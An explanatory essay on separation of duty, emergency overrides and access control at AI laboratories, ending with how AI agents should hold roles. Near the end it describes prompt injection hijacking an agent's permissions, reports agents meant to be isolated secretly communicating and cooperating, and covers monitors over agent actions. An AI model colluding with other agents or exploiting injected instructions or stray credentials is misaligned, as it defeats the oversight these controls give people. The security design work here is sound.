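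The person who uses the override must not be able to alter the record of its use. The simplest way to prevent this is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not change or delete old ones. No emergency permission, including the sealed account's, should extend to that system.

How long a review can wait depends on the harm the override might have caused. The review of Dara's withdrawal of a model can wait until Monday. If a laboratory did allow emergency reading despite the risk, someone should watch the session live, and the limit on outgoing data should stay in force. At 10 megabits per second, the 500 GB four-bit version of the model would take about 111 hours to copy. Even if a thief renewed a one-hour override continuously from Friday evening, a reviewer on Monday morning could still stop the copy. Without the limit, the copy would finish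 days before the review.

The system has to grant the request on Sunday, so it can only record that a review is due on Monday and cannot treat that review as an ordinary obligation. To enforce the deadline, the laboratory could suspend the reviewer's own approval rights if the review is late, instead of taking the emergency stop away from Dara. *Fact sheet 14*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, asks organisations to follow up each use of emergency access as a nonconformity, a departure from the rules that someone has to explain. Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, also requires care providers to check logs systematically, according to its *Systematic follow-up of logs*.

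### False emergencies

*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* points out that everyone trained to respond to medical emergencies can open confidential records, even without a medical reason. Hospital staff who misuse this access usually just type in a false reason. At an AI laboratory, an employee who wanted the weights could crash a training run and then ask to open the files to repair it. A reviewer who checked only whether the run had crashed would find the employee's reason true.

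The review should therefore also ask what caused the emergency and whether the person's actions matched the fault. Data from other systems can help answer both questions. A Norwegian hospital's procedure, *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025), compares lookups with the employee's job history and the patient's hospital stays. A laboratory could similarly compare each override with the on-call rota, the run's error messages and the amount of data that left the cluster. The reviewer should investigate if Eli's account changed the run's settings an hour before the crash, or if he was not on call that night.

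Intruders can also use false emergencies as a distraction. If an intruder triggers ten harmless overrides on a Saturday, staff may not respond to a harmful eleventh one.

The threat of discovery deters some people more than others. The northern Norwegian trust recorded 22 incidents involving its patient record system in three years, dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings. Those penalties matter much less to an engineer who plans to leave the country with a copy of the model than to a curious nurse who wants to keep her job, so a laboratory cannot rely on later review to protect its weights.

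## Separation of duty in teams with too few people

The example laboratory has one Releaser, so every release waits when Gus is away. A start-up with three employees may not have enough people to separate the steps at all. It should count how many people the rules require before deciding which rules to relax.

### Counting people

If a laboratory requires a different person to train a model, evaluate it, release it and grant access to the systems involved, it needs four people. If one person may both evaluate and release the model, three are enough. To keep working while any one person is away, the laboratory needs five people in the first case and four in the second.

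The same reasoning works for any set of steps. Each step is a point, and a line joins two points if the same person must not do both steps. Each point gets the colour of the person who does that step, so joined points must have different colours. The smallest number of colours that works is the fewest people who can do the job. If all four steps conflict with each other, the job needs four people. If only evaluation and release don't conflict, one person can do both, and three people are enough.

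The number of people a team needs depends more on which steps conflict than on how many conflicts there are. Three steps that all conflict with each other need three people, but four steps whose conflicts form a ring need only two, because steps opposite each other in the ring don't conflict and one person can do both.

This count assumes that everyone can do every step and that a history check stops people from doing conflicting steps on the same model. If static constraints fix each person's job, every job needs its own substitute, so covering absences takes many more people.

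| Separation | Nobody away | One away, anyone may do any step | One away, fixed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| All, but one person may evaluate and release | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Training apart from the other three | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, studied this tension between separation and cover. They began thinking about it after Hurricane Katrina, when organisations had to respond to an emergency that also kept their own staff from work. Their resiliency policy requires that after any s people have gone, the rest still have every permission for a task. Suppose the task takes n permissions and a separation-of-duty policy demands at least k people. Then the number of staff, m, must satisfy both of these conditions:

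m ≥ k + s

m ≥ ⌈(s + 1)n / (n − k + 1)⌉

With four permissions, four people and one absence, the second condition gives 8 / 1 = 8, as in the table. Each person may hold only one permission, because three people could complete the task if anyone held two. Each permission needs two holders to cover the absence.

Absences are much easier to cover when the policy requires only two people. In an example from Li, Wang and Tripunitara, a finance office must endorse a request, issue the cheque and log the payment. Alice can endorse and issue, Bob can endorse and log, and Carl can issue and log, so any two of them can complete a payment but nobody can do it alone. A three-person laboratory could divide the write, sign and promote permissions in the same way. One person could then write weights and sign reports, so the laboratory would still need the history check.

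### When only some people can do each step

On a small team, the person who trains models and the person who runs the identity system may not know how to do each other's jobs. Wang and Li describe the general case in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*. They define a workflow as a set of steps, some of which must come before others, with a list of roles that may do each step and constraints on who may do which combinations of steps. The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether each step can be assigned to a person without breaking any of these rules.

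Assigning people to steps under separation-of-duty rules is NP-complete, which means that a valid assignment is easy to check but no known method always finds one quickly. Wang and Li proved this using graph colouring, a problem already known to be hard, by treating steps as points and people as colours. The hard cases have many more steps than people, which is rare in a workplace.

They also showed why the problem stays manageable when there are few steps and the only rules require different people for certain steps. If there are k steps, any step that at least k people can do can always be filled, because the other steps occupy at most k − 1 of them. Only steps with fewer than k candidates need checking, and those have at most kᵏ combinations. For the nine steps of a release, that is about 387 million, which a computer can check in minutes. Trying every way to assign 2,000 employees to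 nine steps would mean checking about 5 × 10²⁹ combinations.

Later researchers extended such methods to every constraint that treats people alike. *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) notes that all the constraints in the ANSI standard are of this kind. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) reports that, if a common conjecture about hard problems is true, no method can improve much on this growth in general.

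Rules about particular people are harder. Wang and Li wanted to forbid relatives from doing conflicting steps, because they are much more likely to collude, but found that there is probably no method for such rules whose difficulty depends only on the number of steps. This may not matter much in practice, since Karapetyan and Gutin (2021) concluded in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* that ordinary solvers can handle most realistic cases. With ten people and four steps, there are only 10,000 possible assignments.

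For a start-up, the rule about relatives matters more than the mathematics. If two of three founders are married to each other, the company has at most two people who are independent of each other.

### Absences during a long release

A release takes weeks, and people come and go during that time. Wang and Li therefore defined three levels of resiliency, each for up to t people away:

- Static resiliency covers people who are away before the work starts, and suits a process that takes about fifteen minutes.
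- Decremental resiliency also covers people who leave partway through and do not return, as may happen over a day.
- Dynamic resiliency covers people who leave and come back, so different people may be away at each step.

Suppose Ana, Chen, Dara and Hana can each do all four steps, and only evaluation and release may share a person. Ana trains the model and Chen evaluates it. Chen is ill on release day, so Dara releases it. Chen returns, but Hana is away when the operations staff need access to the released model. Ana, Chen and Dara have each done a step that conflicts with granting access, so the work stops, even though only one person was ever away at a time. The team passes the static and decremental tests but fails the dynamic one. The team can avoid the problem by granting that access before training starts.

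Testing static resiliency is NP-hard, and testing the other two kinds is PSPACE-complete, as is the reachability problem for grants. Large workflows can therefore be impractical to test, but a small team can work through the cases by hand.

A team also needs to know how often absences will stop its work. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) objects that an earlier measure seems to treat a day with nobody away as no more likely than a day with one particular group away. A laboratory can instead estimate absences from its own leave records. For example, if each person is away on 10 per cent of working days, independently of the others, a task that needs all four members of a team can go ahead on 66 per cent of days. A task that needs any three of the four can go ahead on 95 per cent of days.

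### What to split first

Under control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, organisations document which duties need separating and set access accordingly. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the control for moderate-impact and high-impact systems only. The control's discussion singles out one pair of duties to separate, administering access and administering audit functions. Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, which cites the NIST catalogue, gives six examples of functions that different individuals should perform: development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning. A start-up that assigned each function to a different person would need six people.

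A very small laboratory should first require a second person's approval for changing access and for reading the weight files, even if that person is the only colleague. Anyone who can change access without approval can undo every other rule, and nobody can recall a copied checkpoint. These approvals are also easy to arrange, because the second person doesn't need to know how to train or test a model.

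The next priority is to separate training from signing the evaluation report. If Ana does both, nobody else examines the model before customers use it.

A small team can leave separating evaluation from release until last. A larger laboratory should keep them apart, but both steps check the trainer's work, so one honest person doing both can still stop a tampered model. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri suggest a similar compromise for purchases, in which the person who places an order may also record the invoice, as long as someone else authorises payment.

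| Team | Division of work | What one person can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Ana trains. Chen evaluates and releases. Both must approve changes to access and any reading of the files. | Chen can release a model after careless tests, and Ana can ruin a checkpoint |
| Three | Hana takes over access, with a second approval from Ana or Chen. Ana reviews the log of Hana's changes. | The same |
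| Four | Dara either covers for absences or takes over releases from Chen. | The same if Dara only covers, but Chen can no longer release alone if Dara takes over |

Reviewing the log is a fifth step, but the three-person team does not need a fourth person for it. Log review conflicts with granting access but not with training, so Ana can do both the training and the review.

The fourth person, Dara, can either take over releases or act as cover. If Dara takes over releases, all four people have to be available, which happens on 66 per cent of days in the illustrative figures. A laboratory should accept that if it can let a release wait two weeks for someone's holiday. Otherwise it should use Dara as cover first, because a team that regularly gets stuck will start to share passwords.

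### Substitutes for missing people

Accountants have long dealt with the same shortage. COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies, acknowledged in its 2006 guidance for smaller public companies that they may be unable to separate every duty. It suggested that managers compensate by reviewing transactions and reconciliations themselves. Auditors call such measures compensating controls. A laboratory can choose from at least six, some of which stop an action while others only reveal it afterwards.

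A reviewer borrowed from another team can prevent a bad release if the system blocks promotion of a checkpoint without that person's signature. The reviewer needs no more access than an Evaluator, so borrowing one does not give another person read access to the checkpoint. However, borrowed reviewers know less about the model, and two teams that review each other's work may start approving everything. A company with only one team could ask an investor's technical staff or a university colleague to review releases under a confidentiality agreement.

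Outside evaluators have more time and skill for finding flaws in a model, and their report can expose a trainer who hid one. They usually cannot block a release, which is also true at the large developers. They examine the model, not the access system, so they are unlikely to notice that Hana has given an account to a friend.

Automatic checks prevent only the problems someone specified in advance. Besides checking history and checksums, software can run the same tests on every model, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient test after seeing the score. But software cannot judge an unexpected answer, and the person who maintains the checks can switch them off. In a three-person company that person may well be Ana, so changes to the checks need the same second approval as changes to access.

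Logs that the team cannot alter are the best substitute for an auditor. The simplest arrangement is to send every entry to an account that a board member or an outside accountant controls. That person needs to read only the alerts about new grants of read access and opened files. But logs only detect theft, and a thief could finish copying the model before the recipient saw the alert.

A delay can let a team prevent misuse instead of only detecting it. Suppose every new grant of read access takes effect 72 hours after the system notifies the whole team. If Hana adds an accomplice at six on Friday evening, her colleagues see the notice at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later, and have nine hours to cancel the grant. A 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, before they saw the notice. The same method works for releases, but the laboratory should exempt emergency stops. Delaying new grants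 does not protect against people who already have access.

Rotation, in which people periodically swap jobs, exposes schemes that need the perpetrator's constant attention. If Hana has hidden an extra account, Dara may find it while managing access for a month. Compulsory holidays have a similar effect.

In a small laboratory, rotating the trainers reduces the number of people who can sign for later versions of a model. If Ana, Chen and Hana take turns training successive versions, the ancestor rule bars all three from signing for the third. The team should keep at least one person who never trains models, and rotate access administration and log review instead.

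### Evidence from fraud cases

Nobody publishes comparable statistics on insiders at AI laboratories, but accountants have collected a great deal of data on employee theft. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveyed its members online between July and September 2025. Each respondent described the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. Of the 10,276 responses, the ACFE used 2,402, which came from 143 countries and territories. It required a completed investigation and reasonable certainty about who was responsible.

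One person acted alone in 51 per cent of the cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people took part in 18 per cent, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31 per cent, with a median loss of $324,000. When examiners named who else had taken part, 48 per cent of the answers were other employees and 29 per cent were vendors.

These figures are further evidence that people do not decide to steal independently of one another, since pairs of thieves would otherwise be far rarer than single thieves. But the survey overstates how common collusion is, because examiners report their largest case and groups steal more. It also omits thefts that never happened because a would-be thief found no accomplice, so it does not show that separation of duty fails half the time.

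ACFE also asked examiners about the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33 per cent of cases, someone overriding existing controls in 19 per cent and a lack of management review in 18 per cent. The share of overrides is a reason for a small laboratory to avoid rules that it cannot follow when someone is ill.

Organisations with fewer than 100 employees accounted for 22 per cent of cases and had the highest median loss, $126,000, though the median for the largest organisations was close, at $123,000. The small organisations had far fewer controls.

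| Control | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Hotline for reporting suspicions | 24% | 85% |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% |

Payment tampering occurred in 18 per cent of cases at small organisations and 8 per cent at larger ones. One would expect a higher rate where a single person handles the accounts.

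Organisations that rotated jobs or required holidays had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for the others, and found the fraud after 8 months instead of 12. Those that ran surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and found the fraud after 8 months, against $149,000 and 16 months for those that didn't. These comparisons don't prove that either measure caused the difference. All 18 controls in the survey, including a code of conduct, were associated with lower losses, so part of the difference may be due to good management.

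Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. This may be the most useful finding for a small company, which can give its staff an address for sending tips to a board member or lawyer at almost no cost.

Fraud is an imperfect guide to the theft of model weights. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone noticed, which gave rotation and audits time to work, whereas a thief needs to copy a checkpoint only once. The survey also leaves out cases in which nobody identified the culprit, and a foreign intelligence service would try hard to avoid being identified. The results are more relevant to tampering and to misuse of administrative power, which often leave evidence that a colleague can find.

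### The case for a small, trusted team

Some founders would argue that three people who have known each other for years are safer than thirty strangers with elaborate rules. They have a point about copying, since the illustrative risk used earlier gives a 3 per cent chance of a theft in a year with three readers and 26 per cent with thirty.

The argument is much weaker for tampering. If each of the three can train, approve and release a model alone, the chance that one of them, or a thief with one of their passwords, releases a tampered model is also about 3 per cent a year. If two must take part knowingly and their risks are independent, the chance falls to 0.03 per cent. The risks may not be independent in a small team, because close friends are more likely than strangers to cover for each other.

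Judging by the fraud data, long acquaintance is also a poor safeguard. ACFE found that 88 per cent of perpetrators had never been charged with fraud. Those with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year, perhaps because long service tends to bring more authority. Chen's trust in Ana, however strong, does not protect against someone who has stolen her password.

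The founders can keep most of the advantage of a small team by limiting who can read the weights while letting more people review the work. If a fourth person approves requests and signs reports but cannot open the files, still only three people can read the weights, and each of them now needs approval to do so.

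## AI agents as holders of roles

A start-up with three employees might try to fill a fourth job with an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. An agent can test a model and write a report on it at any hour. Whether it can also serve as the fourth person in a separation-of-duty rule depends on whether it counts as a user.

The 2004 standard defines users as people, although ANSI notes that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". Adding agents to the set USERS would be easy because every formula in the standard would still work. But the formulas for separation of duty would then count each agent as another person.

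### How many agents a laboratory runs

The question was hypothetical in 2004, but frontier laboratories now run many agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so this one platform ran between five and six agents per employee. At that ratio, the ten-person example laboratory would have about 57 agents.

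Agents also write most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in May 2026 at more than 80 per cent. The company's filing to sell shares to the public says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or give the share of code that reaches production without human edits. The filing also warns that no third party has verified several of the company's internal metrics.

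People still direct this work but have less time for each piece of it. In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its staff for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose Ana, who holds only the Trainer role, starts one agent to train a checkpoint and another to evaluate it. The Trainer and Evaluator roles both inherit the Researcher role's permission to query the model. The laboratory can give the agents access in three ways.

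**Operator's roles.** The agents log in as Ana and can do whatever she can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents or run them under their own accounts, because it is quick. The evaluation agent then has more access than it needs and can overwrite the checkpoint it is testing. The logs show only Ana's name, so Ivo cannot tell which actions were hers. One accidental benefit is that if Ana also became an Evaluator and her agent tried to sign the report, a history check would block the signature because her name is on the checkpoint.

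The design is most dangerous for Eli, because any agent he starts while his Cluster Engineer role is active can read the weights. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an error log and the model follows them. An attacker who got Eli's agent to read such text could use all of Eli's permissions.

**A role of its own.** Hana creates an account for each agent and assigns one to Trainer and the other to Evaluator. Each agent gets roughly the permissions its work requires, and the logs record them separately. But the evaluation agent can sign the report on Ana's checkpoint, which Ana is not allowed to do. The static constraint is satisfied because each account holds only one of the exclusive roles, and the history check passes because the two names differ. Ana can therefore train a model and approve it without involving anyone else.

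The job service also has its own account, but it is safer than an agent because it performs only a few fixed operations. An agent that accepts open-ended instructions lets whoever writes them use its permissions.

**Only what both hold.** The agent has its own account and role, but can use a permission only if its operator has it too:

perms(agent session) = perms(operator) ∩ perms(agent)

The training agent can query the model and write weights. For the evaluation agent, the formula gives {query, sign} ∩ {query, write} = {query}, so it can run every test and draft the report, but somebody else has to sign it.

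| Design | Training agent can | Evaluation agent can | Name in the logs | Can Ana alone train and sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's roles | Query, write | Query, write | Ana | No |
| A role of its own | Query, write | Query, sign | Each agent | Yes |
| Only what both hold | Query, write | Query | Each agent | No |

The formula also applies to agents that start other agents. If Ana's training agent starts a helper, the helper gets only the permissions that Ana, the training agent and the helper all hold, so adding an agent can never widen access. An agent must not choose the roles of the helpers it creates, for the same reason that Hana must not grant roles to herself.

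The laboratory also has to decide which of Ana's permissions to compare. If it uses only the roles active in her session, her agents stop when she logs out. If it uses all the roles she holds, they can work overnight and still lose access if Hana takes a role away from her. Long training runs still need their own service accounts.

The third design is the best default, but it doesn't prevent every conflict. If the laboratory uses the dynamic constraint and lets Ana hold Evaluator as well as Trainer, the evaluation agent can sign again. The signature carries the agent's name, so a history check that compares only account names accepts it.

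### What counts as a different person

Every separation-of-duty rule assumes that two users are two parties. With agents, the laboratory has to choose what to count.

Counting accounts is the simplest option because products already do it. With the constraint ({Trainer, Evaluator, Releaser}, 2), a release still takes at least three accounts, but Ana could control all three. Even accounts run by different people may not be independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and cooperated.

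Counting responsible humans closes the gap that Ana used. The laboratory records one person for each agent and applies the constraint to everything that person controls:

∀(rs, n) ∈ SSD, ∀h ∈ PEOPLE: |(roles of h and of all h's agents) ∩ rs| < n

The system now counts Ana's Trainer role and her agent's Evaluator role together, so it refuses to make the agent an Evaluator. The agent can hold the Researcher role instead and run tests for her, while Chen signs. The three-person start-up still counts as three people, however many agents it runs.

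The same rule applies to code. A laboratory that requires two people to approve changes to the job service has not met the requirement if Ana's agent writes the change and Ana reviews it. Ben has to review it as well.

Deciding who is responsible for an agent can be difficult. If one agent starts another, the system can trace the chain back to the person who started the first. If a schedule starts an agent, the person who wrote the schedule is responsible. It is harder to decide when Ana writes the evaluation agent's instructions and then transfers the agent to Chen an hour before it signs. The record should therefore include everyone who wrote or changed the instructions, just as it includes anyone who changed the data for a training run.

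Counting the humans involved does not show whether their agents share weaknesses. Suppose Ana's agent trains a checkpoint and Chen's agent evaluates it, and both run on the same model. If that model has a blind spot, Chen's agent may overlook a fault that Ana's agent introduced. If the model has a hidden behaviour, both agents may have it. Suppose also that an evaluation agent misses a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time. Three agents with independent errors would all miss it 0.1 per cent of the time, but three copies of one model might all miss it 10 per cent of the time.

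Counting underlying models addresses this problem but creates others. Ana could run her two agents on different models and still direct both. The rule would also block too much in a laboratory that uses its own model for most of its work. If all the code Claude writes at Anthropic counted as one party's work, almost every change would need a human or another company's model as its independent reviewer. Sending unreleased work to a competitor's model would create a new risk of leaks.

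Two models with different checksums may also be related. An agent might run on the checkpoint that Ana fine-tuned to make the one under test, so the laboratory should compare the models' ancestors, as it does for signatures. The example laboratory has trained only one model, so all agents that run on its own checkpoints would count as one party.

| What the rule counts | Ana's two agents, same model | Ana's agent and Chen's agent, same model | What the rule misses |
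|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Two parties | Two parties | One person behind many accounts |
| Responsible humans | One party | Two parties | Shared flaws, and people who approve without looking |
| Underlying models | One party | One party | One person who directs several models |

For a checkpoint, the laboratory should always require different humans. If an agent does the evaluation, the laboratory should also require either an unrelated model or a person who examines some of the test results directly. Chen could, for example, read a random sample of the model's answers before signing. This takes longer than approving the agent's summary, but a signature based only on the summary adds no check.

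### NIST's project and other proposals

Official work on these questions is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The concept paper lists questions about how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, how to tie an agent's identity to a human who approves its actions, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. One of the three suggested uses is software development and deployment, which fits a laboratory's work. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

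The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By November, the centre had published a summary of them but was still inviting comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

NIST's blog post draws on those comments and answers some of the paper's questions. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. That rules out agents that log in as Ana. The post also wants access to narrow each time someone delegates it, as in the third design, and names several technical standards that could help:

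- OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password.
- SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity.
- Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for specific actions instead of broad categories of access.
- Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry information about what each agent may do along a chain of people and agents.

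None of these determines whether two agents count as different parties, which also matters when agents approve requests. In comments to NIST, the company SpruceID proposed that an agent's request for further rights could go to a human or to another authorised agent. Ana's second agent could then approve a request from her first unless the system compared the humans responsible for them.

Neither NIST document reports a test of any of the designs. Anthropic has published some measurements of monitoring, which is a different control. According to Raj, every agent action on the company's platform passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to humans. These figures do not show how many harmful actions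 the monitor allowed, or how many an access rule would have stopped.

### Are roles too coarse for agents?

A role describes a job that someone does for months, while an agent's task may last ten minutes. Critics therefore argue that roles give agents too much access and can't be defined in advance to cover what they will need. In a comment to NIST, Aegis Labs (2026) argued that agents are a third kind of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) warns that a running agent may choose a resource that its policy was not written to cover. It proposes requiring agents to pass a safety certification before they act in sensitive settings. Both groups are little known, but NIST shares part of the concern. Its post lists broad role-based access among the problems that agents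 will make worse, because they can quickly try many routes to a goal and may exploit forgotten credentials.

The criticism is right about the Trainer role, which lets Ana's agent write to every checkpoint in the store, although today's task involves only one run. Creating a role for each task would not help much, because if the laboratory's 57 agents each took on one new task every working day, Hana would have to create over 14,000 roles a year.

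It is better to use the role as an upper limit and issue narrower permissions for each task. Ana's agent could hold the Trainer role but receive a credential that only lets it add checkpoints to one run's folder for two hours. The system then refuses the unforeseen request by default, and the agent has to ask for more access.

Roles remain useful because some rules have to outlast the task. The laboratory can make Trainer and Evaluator mutually exclusive once, but writing an exclusion for every pair of short-lived credentials would be impractical. Ivo can also review seven roles, whereas nobody would read 14,000 task permissions. Such a review matters because small changes add up. Carlucci and colleagues observed that code review judges changes one at a time, so it does not catch a gradual loosening of the rules. With roles, the laboratory can compare the changes with a fixed upper limit.

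This arrangement produces more refusals, which someone has to handle. If every agent on Anthropic's platform asked for approval once an hour, each employee, including the lawyers and salespeople, would answer between five and six requests an hour. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. It mentions approving an agent's plan in advance as one remedy. Ana could approve a plan that lists the run, the folder and the tests, and her agent would ask again only if it needed something outside the plan. Her approval could not add permission to sign the report, because the plan can only use permissions that Ana and the agent both hold.
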